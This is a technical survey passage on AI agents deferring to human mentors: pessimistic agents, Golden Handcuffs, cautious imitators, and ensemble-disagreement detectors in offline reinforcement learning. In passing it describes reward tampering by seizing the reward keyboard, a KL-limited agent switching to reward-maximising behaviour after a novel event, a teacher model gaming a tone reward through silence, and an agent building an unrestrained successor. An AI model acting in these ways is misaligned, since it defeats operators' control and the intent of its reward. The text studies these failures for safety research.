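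Plaut and colleagues give a medical example similar to the missing bolt. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance based on size would treat two very different cases as alike, and a better measure would place them far apart. The agent only needs to know how far the current state is from the nearest relevant answer, not how that distance is calculated. However, the proof assumes that the distance is always correct, and building a detector for unfamiliar states that measures it correctly is a major open problem.

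*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) shows how a detector can fail in practice. The experiments used CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent tended to jump over it and keep running right. A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor.

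The researchers tried five triggers based on how unsure the agent was about its next action. All five improved its results, but the agent mostly asked for help after reaching the wall on the right, when it had already passed the coin. They also tried a program that detects unusual observations, which worked better on the agent's internal representation of the game than on the raw images. Asking at random steps did about as well as the best of these methods and clearly better than the five uncertainty triggers, probably because random requests often came before the mistake.

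To find out whether a better trigger was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two triggers on the test levels, which a real agent couldn't do. Both did far better than the others. With the trigger that used the images, the agent asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. With the trigger that used only the agent's internal representation, it asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, and seemed to ask mainly near ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent probably never learned to represent the coin, since running right had always been enough to earn the reward. If so, no measure of distance within that representation could have revealed that the coin had moved.

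This was one game with one training method, and the scores didn't include a penalty for asking. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark with a wider range of environments. Its agents never interact with the expert during training, so they have to learn when to hand over control without practising it.

### Slow and mistaken mentors

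Both theories assume that the mentor's action takes effect in the same step as the request. If the mentor needs ten steps to respond, the harm from the delay depends on where the agent waits. Waiting ten steps on the river bank with γ = 0.99 reduces the value of crossing by about 10%. Waiting ten steps on a bridge with a 1% chance of collapsing at each step creates about a 10% chance of losing the robot. The robot therefore has to ask before it steps onto the bridge, which means checking the states it could reach over the next ten steps as well as its next action. These checks make handovers more frequent, and they don't help with a danger that none of the robot's models predicts ten steps ahead.

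A mentor's mistake can also do more harm by misleading the agent than it does directly. Suppose a bridge has a 30% chance of collapsing at each crossing, and the mentor crosses it once by mistake without it collapsing. In Kosoy's algorithm, Bayes' rule then eliminates the true candidate, because that candidate gave the mentor's choice a probability of zero. The remaining candidates all allow the crossing, so the agent may now cross every day without asking, until the bridge collapses.

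*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) tests less reliable experts on agents that, like Kosoy's, pick a candidate at random and follow its best policy. One expert took an optimal action with a set probability and otherwise chose at random among the other actions. In the worst case, watching this expert did not reduce the agent's regret. A hostile expert that rarely acted optimally gave the agent more regret than it would have had with no expert, because the expert made the agent believe it was in a different environment. When the hostile expert acted optimally often enough, the agent still identified the right environment and its regret fell to zero.

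The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues hold even if the mentor is imperfect, but they ensure only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor. If the mentor takes the same small risk of catastrophe at every step, an agent that matches the mentor will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI at all.

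## Can an agent avoid dangers that nobody has described to it?

An agent that asks for help when its candidate models disagree will miss any danger that none of them predicts. Its designers could never list every danger, so Cohen and Hutter give the agent so many candidates that, for any reasonably simple event that has never happened, at least one predicts that the event would end all reward forever. An agent that plans for the worst of these candidates leaves anything new to its mentor, even if nobody has told it which new things are dangerous.

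### The pessimistic agent

At each step, the agent works out the best worst-case value it can achieve over its plausible set, the top share β of its posterior. It also roughly estimates what the mentor could achieve by drawing one environment at random from its posterior and one mentor policy from a second posterior, then calculating the value of that policy in that environment. It hands control to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Otherwise it follows the plan with the best worst case.

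Suppose the delivery robot's worst-case value is 0.6, and the mentor it has drawn is worth 0.9. The robot hands over if the random margin is below the difference, 0.3. If the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, this happens 15% of the time. The margin can be arbitrarily small, so even a slight apparent advantage sometimes leads to a handover.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of a handover goes to zero. They give no rate for either. They assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the candidates, and that real rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount.

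### Why it leaves new things to the mentor

In the safety theorem, an event is any property of the history and the next action that a program can check within certain limits on time and memory, such as "the robot steps onto the north bridge". For an event that has never happened, the proof uses an environment identical to the true one except that all reward stops once the event occurs.

1. Checking for the event takes little extra computation, so the class of candidates that contains the true environment also contains the copy. Let w be the prior of the true environment and cw the prior of the copy.
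2. Until the event happens, both predict every observation equally well, so the copy's posterior stays at exactly c times the truth's.
3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's posterior never falls below δw. The copy's posterior then never falls below cδw.
4. If 1 − β is smaller than cδw, the other candidates hold less than a share β between them, so the plausible set always includes the copy.
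5. Any plan whose next action triggers the event now has a worst-case value of zero. If another plan has a positive worst-case value, the agent chooses that plan. If none does, it hands over.

In both cases, the agent does not trigger the event itself. Solving for δ gives the theorem: the probability that the agent is never the first to cause the event is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(cw).

With β = 0.9999, c = 0.01 and w = 0.1, the bound is 1 − 0.0001/0.001 = 0.9. With β = 0.999 it is zero, and with β = 0.99999 it is 0.99. If the true environment had a prior of only one in a million, β would have to be within one billionth of 1 for the bound to reach 0.9.

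The 90% probability applies jointly to all events for which c is at least 0.01, because the protection can fail only if the true model's posterior drops too low, in which case it fails for all of them at once. The designers therefore don't have to know which events matter. If the mentor causes an event and the rewards continue, the copy has made a false prediction and drops out, so the mentor can open up new options for the agent by trying them.

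An event in this sense depends on the action the agent is about to take, not on its result. If the event is "the robot is in the river", stepping onto a bridge with a 1% chance of collapse does not trigger it. The copy lowers the value of crossing by at most 0.01, so the robot may still cross. If the bridge collapses, every action the robot could take next counts as the event. The robot then hands control to the mentor, and the theorem holds because the mentor took the action. The event that protects the robot is "the robot takes an action with more than a 1% chance of putting it in the river". The theorem also covers this event if a program can check it quickly enough.

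Cohen and Hutter also suggest informally, without claiming to settle the matter, that pessimism could discourage an agent from tampering with its own reward. Suppose somebody types the agent's rewards on a keyboard. In one candidate model, the reward is whatever the keyboard sends, and in another, it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent might gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its plausible set would value this plan no higher than its value under the second model, which is presumably very low.

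### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, reach a similar result with a simpler agent. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but some of the agent's candidate models allow rewards as low as −L, for some large L. The agent maximises its average value over the posterior. Once it has a long record of good rewards, trying something new could gain it little and lose it a great deal. If its best available value is −1 or lower, it hands control to a mentor for that step.

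Suppose L is 999 and the ferry is reliably worth 0.6. A new bridge would be worth 1, but candidates with a total probability of p predict a reward of −999 forever after the crossing. The crossing is then worth 1 − 1000p, so the robot takes the ferry unless p is below 1 in 2,500. If every available action carries a risk of at least 1 in 500 of that outcome, the best value is −1 or lower, and the robot hands over.

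The designers don't have to name the danger, because the agent considers every environment that a program can describe and gives higher priors to those with shorter programs. For any new event that is simple to describe, some of these environments give −L forever after it happens.

The *stopping complexity* of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at exactly that moment. "Halt when the robot first steps onto a bridge" is a short program, so that moment has a low stopping complexity and counts as very novel. An ordinary later crossing has a high stopping complexity, because a program must include a lot of detail to pick it out from the others.

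Ebtekar and Cohen combine each program that fits the history with a stopping program. The combination predicts normal life until the stopping program halts, then a reward of −L from that point on. Combinations that use a k-bit stopping program hold about 2^(−k) of the posterior, however long the history is. If that share is large enough compared with 1/L, the agent's value falls to −1 or below and the agent hands over.

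It follows that the agent is never the first to cause an event E if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. If a mentor causes the event, the agent also hands over immediately afterwards, so a mentor can limit the damage or shut the agent down.

One demonstration of an action may not be enough to let the agent perform it, because "the second time the robot crosses the bridge" is also a new event, and only slightly harder to describe than the first. If L is 1,000 times the required minimum, the theorem implies that the agent won't perform the action until mentors have performed it 36 times.

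### The price of a large L

The agent hands over for safety only a limited number of times. A value of −1 or lower means that the agent gives a substantial probability to negative rewards in the near future. When those rewards fail to appear, the candidates that predicted them lose ground. The evidence for the truth over the agent's average forecast can never exceed ln(1/w), so this can't go on forever. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the expected number of such handovers is at most

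L · ln(1/w)/(1 − γ).

The table gives the bound for w = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, with L at the minimum that the safety theorem requires.

| K(E) + C | Smallest L | Bound on expected safety handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 240,000 |
| 20 bits | 1 million | 240 million |
| 50 bits | 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³² |

A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary program text. A program that recognises when an action will probably injure somebody would be far longer, unless the programming language made the idea easy to express. For a danger that complex, either L is too small and the theorem does not cover it, or L is so large that the bound allows a handover at every step of any realistic lifetime. Cohen and Hutter's agent has the same problem, because more complex events have a smaller c and need a β closer to 1.

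The agent also follows its mentors at random times to learn what they know. At step t, if it is free to do so, it starts a period of following them with probability t^(−1/3), and the period lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. After a million steps, with γ = 0.99, the probability is 1% and each period lasts 230 steps, so the mentors are still in control about 70% of the time. This falls to 26% after a billion steps and 4% after a trillion.

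In return, the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor. Over T steps, the number on which it falls short by more than a small fixed amount grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 steps out of a million, but the constants grow with L². The theorem limits the sum of the squared shortfalls. Each is at most 1, so the sum can never exceed the number of steps. With one mentor, L = 999, w = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the theorem's limit is lower than that only after about 3.5 × 10²¹ steps. The agent may do much better than the theorem guarantees, but Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments, and they say that experiments are needed to determine whether the balance between performance and safety suits real tasks.

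### How the two agents differ

| | Pessimistic agent | Golden Handcuffs |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for | The worst candidate in the plausible set | The average candidate, with losses of up to −L |
| Hands over when | A randomly drawn mentor looks much better, or the worst-case value is zero | The average value is −1 or lower, or at random times |
| Performance | Eventually at least matches one mentor, at no stated rate | Approaches the best of several mentors, at a stated rate |
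| Never the first to cause an event | With probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(cw) | Always, if L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C) |

The second safety guarantee holds with certainty and does not depend on w. Cohen and Hutter follow only the copy of the true environment, which unlucky observations can push out of the plausible set. Ebtekar and Cohen's class contains a disastrous copy of every program that still fits the history, and together these copies keep a fixed share of the posterior whatever the agent observes. Their safety proof doesn't assume that the true environment is among the candidates, although the performance result does.

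Both performance results are relative to the agent's current situation, so they hold even if it is already in a trap. Only the safety theorems provide protection against entering one.

### Imitating a person, and asking when unsure

An agent can also avoid undescribed dangers by doing only what a trusted person would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda study an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and otherwise asks the demonstrator to choose. If one model gives left 0.7 and right 0.3, and another gives left 0.4 and right 0.6, the imitator goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.3. With two models, the probability of asking equals the total variation distance between them.

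As long as the true model stays in the set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be, so it never does by itself what the demonstrator would never do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also bound how much more likely a bad event becomes when the imitator takes over, but this bound is very weak for events that are merely rare. With two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.005, the bound is uninformative for a run of 100 steps unless the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event is below about 1 in 10^14,900.

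In a small simulation, the imitator did much better than the theory requires. A travel agent chose restaurants for three fussy clients, and the imitator had 531,441 candidate models of how she chose. No client quit in 20 runs. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, or on roughly 4% of the occasions when a client wanted a recommendation. If the candidates start out equally probable, the theorem guarantees only that the cubed probabilities of asking sum to at most about 10⁵⁰. However, the simulated travel agent was one of the candidates, which a real person would not be.

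### Staying close to a demonstrated policy

A pure imitator can't do much better than the person it copies. A compromise often used to train language models is to let the agent maximise reward but limit its KL divergence from an imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can fail if the imitator is a good Bayesian.

The proof again relies on copies. For every model of the demonstrator, another model behaves identically until some new event occurs and then pursues maximal reward. The imitator can't distinguish the two from past data, so it has to give the second some probability. If a program needs 30 bits to specify the event, the goal and a few other details, the agent can wait for the event and then pursue near-maximal reward for the rest of its life, with a total KL divergence of at most 30 bits. The demonstrator might never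 have behaved that way. More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep occurring. Copies like these make the pessimistic agents avoid new things, but here they allow the agent to behave in new ways.

Limiting the total variation distance would be worse than limiting the KL divergence. With a total variation limit of 0.01, the agent could move 1% of the probability onto whichever action earns the most reward, even if it had a perfect model of a demonstrator who would never take that action. A finite KL limit rules out any action to which the imitator assigns zero probability.

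Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. One copy of the model played a teacher and another played a student, and the teacher earned reward when the student replied in a positive tone. The teacher could diverge from the original model by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the 20 nats. After that, the original model also predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat one 89% of the time.

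The experiment shows that a modest allowance can be enough for a lasting switch to a simple behaviour that few real teachers would show. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't test whether policies with near-maximal reward are simple.

"RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" proposes using Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious imitator as the reference instead. As long as the true model is in its set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The agent's divergence from the demonstrator is therefore no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the demonstrator. This changes the rule in the title to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Sometimes no policy satisfies the limit, and the agent has to ask for help. The paper could not test the proposal because nobody knew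 how to build a practical version.

### Harmless novelty, and mentors who take the last step

None of these methods can tell a harmful new event from a harmless one. A robot treats a faster ferry it has never used like a rotten bridge until a mentor has tried the ferry. A Golden Handcuffs agent with a large enough L would also call its mentor at step 1,000,000 just because that step number is easy to describe.

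A mentor can enable the agent to use a new ferry, but not to achieve something beyond every mentor's ability. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that their agent may never achieve such things. Their agent, like Cohen and Hutter's, can still beat its mentors by making better use of familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, choosing heads earns 1, choosing tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

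The same example shows a gap in the protection. Suppose an observer watches the choices for a bias towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become 99% certain of a bias. With the agent in charge, the observer is bound to reach that point. Because this would be a new event, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave the decisive choice to the mentor. The mentor then tosses a fair coin as usual and causes an event that would have been unlikely without the agent's earlier choices. This event is harmless, but a dangerous one could happen the same way. The mentor therefore has to be safe in situations the agent has created, as well as in those the mentor would have reached alone. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers still need to study how realistic this is.

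Neither agent is practical. Golden Handcuffs considers every possible program, so no program can compute it exactly. Cohen and Hutter's agent is computable if its candidates have time limits, but it is far too slow unless the class of candidates is very simple. A learned approximation would be least reliable in unprecedented situations, where these agents need it most. Suwandi shows that the error a learned model can make after a particular history grows in inverse proportion to that history's probability, and unprecedented situations tend to be improbable.

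Finally, the agent might build a successor without the same restraint. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. If building a successor is a new event and simple enough to describe, the safety theorem covers it. But if the mentors write and run programs every day, one more program may not count as new.

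## Does disagreement between learned models show where they are wrong?

A robot that learns from experience usually predicts with a neural network rather than a written list of candidate models. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the predictions fit the recorded data. It gives a prediction for any state and action, however unfamiliar, but the prediction doesn't show how many similar cases the network was trained on. The usual remedy is to train several networks and check whether they agree.

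### Several networks in place of a list

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained on the same data, but starting from different random weights and with the data in different orders. Each network predicts the next state from the current state and action, so each is a candidate model of the environment. The networks agree where the robot has plenty of data, because they are all trained to fit the same results. Training doesn't constrain their predictions where the robot has no data, so their different starting weights lead to different predictions there.

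An ensemble is much cruder than the sets of plausible models in the theory. It often has only four to seven members. These usually get equal weight because nobody has given them priors or updated them by Bayes' rule. Nothing guarantees that one of them is right, or that the truth lies between them.

Suppose four networks predict how far the robot will slide when it pushes off across some ice. Each network gives a mean and a standard deviation, which allows for chance variation in the distance. On fresh ice, three networks predict a mean of 2 metres and the fourth predicts 6, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. On rough ice, all four predict a mean of 2 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres. Common uncertainty scores rate these two cases very differently.

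| Score | What it measures | Fresh ice | Rough ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pairwise distance | Gap between the two means that differ most | 4 m | 0 m |
| Ensemble standard deviation | Spread of all the predictions together, including chance | 1.8 m | 2 m |
| Largest predicted noise | Highest standard deviation that any member gives | 0.5 m | 2 m |
| Information gain | Average KL divergence of the members from their combined prediction | 0.56 nats | 0 nats |

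*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compares the first three measures, among others. The ensemble standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the members' average variance and the variance of their means. On fresh ice that is √(0.25 + 3), or 1.8. It therefore combines the members' disagreement with the randomness they predict, while the largest pairwise distance measures only disagreement and the largest predicted noise does not include disagreement.

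The fourth score appears in *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026). It measures how much the next observation would reveal, on average, about which member is right. With four members, the score can't exceed ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so it shows that their predictions conflict but not whether they are 4 metres apart or 400.

### Stopping where the networks disagree

These scores are best known for their use in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record, such as the logs of an older controller, and can't try anything itself until it has finished learning. If the agent plans with one learned model, it tends to find situations where the model predicts better results than it would really get. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) tries to keep the agent's plans out of those situations.

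Their theory starts with an ideal detector. It labels a state and action "known" if somebody can guarantee that the learned model's prediction is within total variation distance α of the truth, and "unknown" otherwise. Kearns and Singh used a similar division to send an agent exploring, while MOReL uses it to keep the agent away. MOReL builds a pessimistic copy of the learned model:

1. After a known state and action, the copy follows the learned model.
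2. After an unknown one, the agent moves to an artificial state called HALT.
3. The agent can never leave HALT, and receives a reward of −κ at every step there.

The agent then looks for the best policy in this copy. The designers built HALT as a trap, so the agent avoids places it can't predict for the same reason it avoids the river.

The performance theorem compares a policy's value V in the real environment with its value Vₚ in the pessimistic copy. If values run from 0 to 1, HALT is worth 0 and the agent knows where it starts, then

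V − γα/(1 − γ) − E[γ^T] ≤ Vₚ ≤ V + γα/(1 − γ).

T is the number of steps the policy takes in the real environment before it first does something unknown, and E[γ^T] is the average of γ^T. The term γα/(1 − γ) comes from the simulation lemma and accounts for errors in the known region. After step T, the agent is in HALT in the copy but still earns rewards in the real environment, which makes a difference of at most 1, discounted by γ^T.

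With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the copy overrates a policy by at most 0.099 and can underrate one by much more. It may underrate a policy by another 0.37 if the policy first does something unknown at step 100, but by less than another 0.01 if that happens at step 500. The agent's chosen policy is therefore worse than the best policy by at most 2 × 0.099 plus E[γ^T] for the best policy. This bound is 0.56 if the best policy leaves the known region at step 100, and 0.20 if it leaves at step 500. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that learns only from the record must sometimes have a loss of this kind, and that their algorithm's loss is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible.

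The theorem's detector compares the learned model with the true one, which the agent doesn't have. The working version instead compares four learned networks with each other and labels a state and action "known" if the largest distance between any two networks is below a threshold. If all four networks make the same mistake, the label is wrong and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

The threshold is the average disagreement on the recorded data plus β standard deviations. The researchers tuned β and the other adjustable numbers by running policies in the real environment. That is easy when the environment is a video simulation, but a robot facing a trap could not tune them this way.

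They also tested how much the threshold matters on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forwards. The thresholds are multiples of the largest disagreement in the recorded data.

| Threshold | Value in the pessimistic copy | Value in the real environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
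| No detector | 3,656 | 2,810 |

With thresholds up to 1, the policy scores lower in the copy than in the real environment, as intended. With no detector, it scores 30% higher in the model than in the real environment. But the strictest threshold gives the worst real performance, below even that of the agent with no detector, because it rules out so much that the planner has trouble finding a good policy.

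### A graded penalty

MOPO, another offline method from 2020, subtracts a penalty λu from the reward at every step, where u is an uncertainty score and λ is a weight the designers choose. Suppose a shortcut passes through one state with an uncertainty score of 2. With λ = 1, the robot loses 2 units of reward by using the shortcut, so it takes it if it otherwise gains more than 2 units. MOReL would either apply no penalty for that state or end the plan there.

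A graded penalty lets the agent weigh a small doubt against a large gain. But the penalty applies only once, while the result of the step may be permanent. If the step has a 10% chance of leading to a trap that reduces total reward by 100, the right penalty is 10, but u does not indicate whether the result would be permanent.

Lu and colleagues point out that MOPO's theory bases the penalty on the distance between the learned model and the true environment, but the working version uses the largest noise predicted by any member. On the fresh ice in the earlier example, the score is only 0.5, although the members' predictions are 4 metres apart.

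On D4RL, a set of benchmarks where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, MOReL averaged 64.4 over 12 datasets and MOPO averaged 36.6. CQL, which learns values without a model of the environment, averaged 54.9. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they don't show that HALT works better than a graded penalty. Lu and colleagues note that MOReL's scores came from a later release of the datasets with better data. When they tuned a MOPO-style agent's uncertainty score, λ, number of networks and length of imagined runs for each dataset, it averaged 65.2.

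### Which score follows the error?

Lu and colleagues also tested the scores directly in two experiments. In the first, they trained networks on data from one policy and tested them on data from other policies in the same environment. In the second, they trained policies inside the learned model with no penalty, then picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They replayed each state and action from those imagined runs in the simulator and compared the model's predicted next state with the simulator's.

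The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the size of the error. The correlation is 1 if the score ranks the errors in exactly the right order and 0 if there is no relation. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner.

| Score | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
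| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest pairwise distance | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| KL divergence between one member and the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The first three scores do about equally well, although the third doesn't measure disagreement. It presumably works because the networks learn to predict more noise where they fit badly. The KL score fails almost completely, so a sensible formula is no evidence that a score works. On HalfCheetah, the first three scores become less reliable when a policy has been exploiting the model, which is when the agent needs them most.

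A rank correlation is also a poor measure of how well a score works as an alarm. When Lu and colleagues treated the worst 1% of errors as events to detect, the best score had an average precision of 0.27, which means that roughly a quarter of the alarms were real, averaged over different thresholds. This is far better than the 0.01 expected by chance, but a robot that asked its mentor for help at each alarm would still make about three needless requests for every useful one.

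In the same experiments, the networks were sometimes accurate far from any past data, and the disagreement scores tracked their errors more closely than distance from that data did. An agent that used disagreement could therefore go to some new places that a distance rule would exclude.

### Near the training data and away from it

More recent evidence comes from models that compress each camera image into a list of numbers, called features, and predict the features of later images. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested five such models from a family called PreJEPA on a simulated running cheetah. All five used the same image encoder but started training from different random numbers.

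From each starting point, Vakalis ran the same five actions in the simulator and in each network, then compared the predicted features with the real ones. In test runs from a policy trained for the task, which stayed close to the training data, the rank correlation between the networks' disagreement and their error was 0.678. In runs with random actions it was 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080), so disagreement gave essentially no information about which predictions were worst. A follow-up varied the starting states and the actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either moved away from the training data.

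The predictions also spread out less than the real outcomes and drifted towards familiar states. That could explain the result, since networks that drift to the same familiar region will agree with each other while the real cheetah goes elsewhere. However, Vakalis did not confirm the full pattern specified in advance and treats the explanation as unproven. Vakalis also cites a 2026 study by Berger and colleagues, which found that disagreement can fall during an imagined run while the physical error grows.

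An obvious correction is to add a measure of how far the agent is from its training data. Vakalis gave this distance and the disagreement equal weight. Within the PreJEPA family, the combined score ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone, by 0.024. Vakalis then applied the same formula to two other model families that had not been used to choose it.

| Score | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
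|---|---|---|
| Disagreement alone | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Disagreement and distance combined | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

The correction made the ranking slightly worse in both families, and in each of the three LeWorldModel runs. This is evidence against only one formula on one task, and a different correction might do better. More importantly, disagreement alone was a good guide to error in TD-MPC2, a mediocre one in LeWorldModel and useless for PreJEPA under random actions. Testing it on only one of these would have given the wrong idea of the others.

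### How all the members can be wrong together

Disagreement between the members of an ensemble can't reveal an error that they all share. The error of member i can be written as b + eᵢ, where b is the shared part and eᵢ is the member's own part. The difference between the predictions of members i and j is eᵢ − eⱼ, so b cancels out. If b is 3 metres and the members' own errors are about 0.1 metres, the predictions of four members lie within a few tenths of a metre of each other and are all about 3 metres off. Adding members gives a better estimate of the size of eᵢ but no information about b.

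Networks trained on the same data can make the same errors. If the robot's record contains a thousand safe crossings, all with loads of 50 kg or less, every network may predict a safe crossing with 80 kg. The networks also have the same design, so they tend to extend patterns in similar ways. Random starting points make some of their predictions differ, but the data and design stay the same.

Training can also make estimates agree whether or not they are right. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train many estimates of an action's value towards a common target. They warn that the estimates can collapse into one without extra measures such as stopping training early.

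Information missing from the observations can have the same effect. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot that approaches a hidden obstacle, loses track of it and predicts a clear path. Similarly, a car might approach a vehicle hidden behind a lorry. If nothing in the camera image hints at the vehicle, every member may predict an empty lane, with no disagreement to warn the driver. A network trained on enough such scenes could learn to predict a chance of hidden traffic, but the largest pairwise distance ignores predicted chance.

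Vakalis found errors that separately trained networks shared. In one test, the networks predicted how a push on the cheetah's joints would change its speed. All five PreJEPA networks shrank the effect towards zero. All three LeWorldModel networks predicted an effect 1.7 to 2.6 times too large and in a nearly unrelated direction, although they predicted the overall change in features fairly well. Networks that all predict almost no effect will largely agree, so comparing them won't reveal that the push matters.

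Planning makes these errors more harmful because a planner searches for plans with high predicted values, which favors overrated ones. Suppose it can choose between a million plans, and each of four networks badly overrates a tenth of them. If the networks err independently, all four overrate about 100 plans, since 0.1⁴ is one in 10,000. A planner that searches for plans all the networks rate highly will favor these. With seven networks, there would probably be no such plans. But if a shared error makes all the networks overrate the same 1% of plans, those 10,000 plans remain however large the ensemble is.

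The Hopper results fit this account. With a loose threshold of 5, the pessimistic copy still overestimated the policy's performance by about 7%, so the planner had found errors that the four networks roughly shared.

### Newer ways to use the signal

If disagreement is most reliable near the training data, an agent can try to stay there and gradually extend the area. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents such an agent, Dyna-SAuR. It starts with recorded data and a definition of failure. An ensemble learns to predict the environment, and the agent counts a state and action as certain if the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge is below a threshold.

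The agent trains a *safety filter* inside the learned model. This second policy changes proposed actions only as much as needed to avoid failures and uncertain regions. The agent then acts in the real environment with the filter on, and the data it collects reduces the ensemble's uncertainty. The certain region grows, so the next filter allows more actions. SafeMDP enlarged its safe area in a similar way, but it relied on a smoothness assumption, whereas Dyna-SAuR relies on its ensemble.

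Eisele and colleagues tested the filter on a cart that has to balance a pole while moving to a goal, and on a simulated walker whose state has 17 numbers. In both, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the three methods they compared it with. None of the ten cart runs had more than one failure. An agent without any safety mechanism earned more reward, however, and the certain region grew much less in the walker. The researchers state that the filter is safe in the real environment only as far as the model is accurate throughout the region it counts as certain. The low number of failures is good indirect evidence that the model was accurate enough in these two tasks.

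Chenreddy and Delage changed how an agent combines the members of an ensemble. Their networks estimate the value of each action directly instead of predicting the next state. An earlier method, SAC-N, takes the lowest estimate for each action separately, so like a robust planner with rectangular sets, it can plan for a combination of low values that no single network predicts.

Their method, ERSAC, accounts for correlations between the estimates. One version draws an ellipsoid around 90% of the members' estimates and plans for the worst point in it. With 1,000 recorded steps from LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, it scored 97 and SAC-N scored 69, on a scale where a reference policy scores 100. With 100,000 steps, the scores were 104 and 98. On a pole-balancing task with 1,000 steps, the score rose only from 76 to 79. The improvement is therefore largest where data is scarce,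 though not in every task. The experiments measured rewards, so they don't show how often the true values lay inside the ellipsoid.

An ensemble's spread is also hard to compare across tasks, since 0.5 may be large in one and small in another. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) uses conformal prediction to set the scale. It sets aside part of the record and, for each step in that part, compares a state's estimated value with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It finds the level below which a chosen share of these gaps fall, then divides the ensemble's spread by that level. The agent becomes more pessimistic where the result is high.

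UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine D4RL datasets, compared with 81.6 for IQL, the method it builds on, and 92.9 for EDAC, which uses a larger ensemble and about ten times as much memory. UNIQ's average may be too high. On one Hopper dataset, the main results give 101.6 as the mean of three runs, but a later test gives 59.3 for one of those runs. Unless the two figures come from different points in training, the other two runs must have averaged 123, which is more than any method scored on any of the datasets.

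Upadhyay describes the calibrated level as a scale factor that carries no guarantee about any particular state. The held-out data comes from the same record as the training data, so it can show how large the gap typically is in states like those recorded, but not how wrong the networks are in states unlike them.

In *When to ASK*, a language model chooses the agent's move when the agent's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The agent crosses a frozen lake, a grid with holes in the ice, and earns 1 if it reaches the goal. To estimate its uncertainty, it runs its single trained policy network 100 times for each decision, each time with a random fifth of the units switched off. This imitates an ensemble without training several networks, though the 100 versions all come from one training run.

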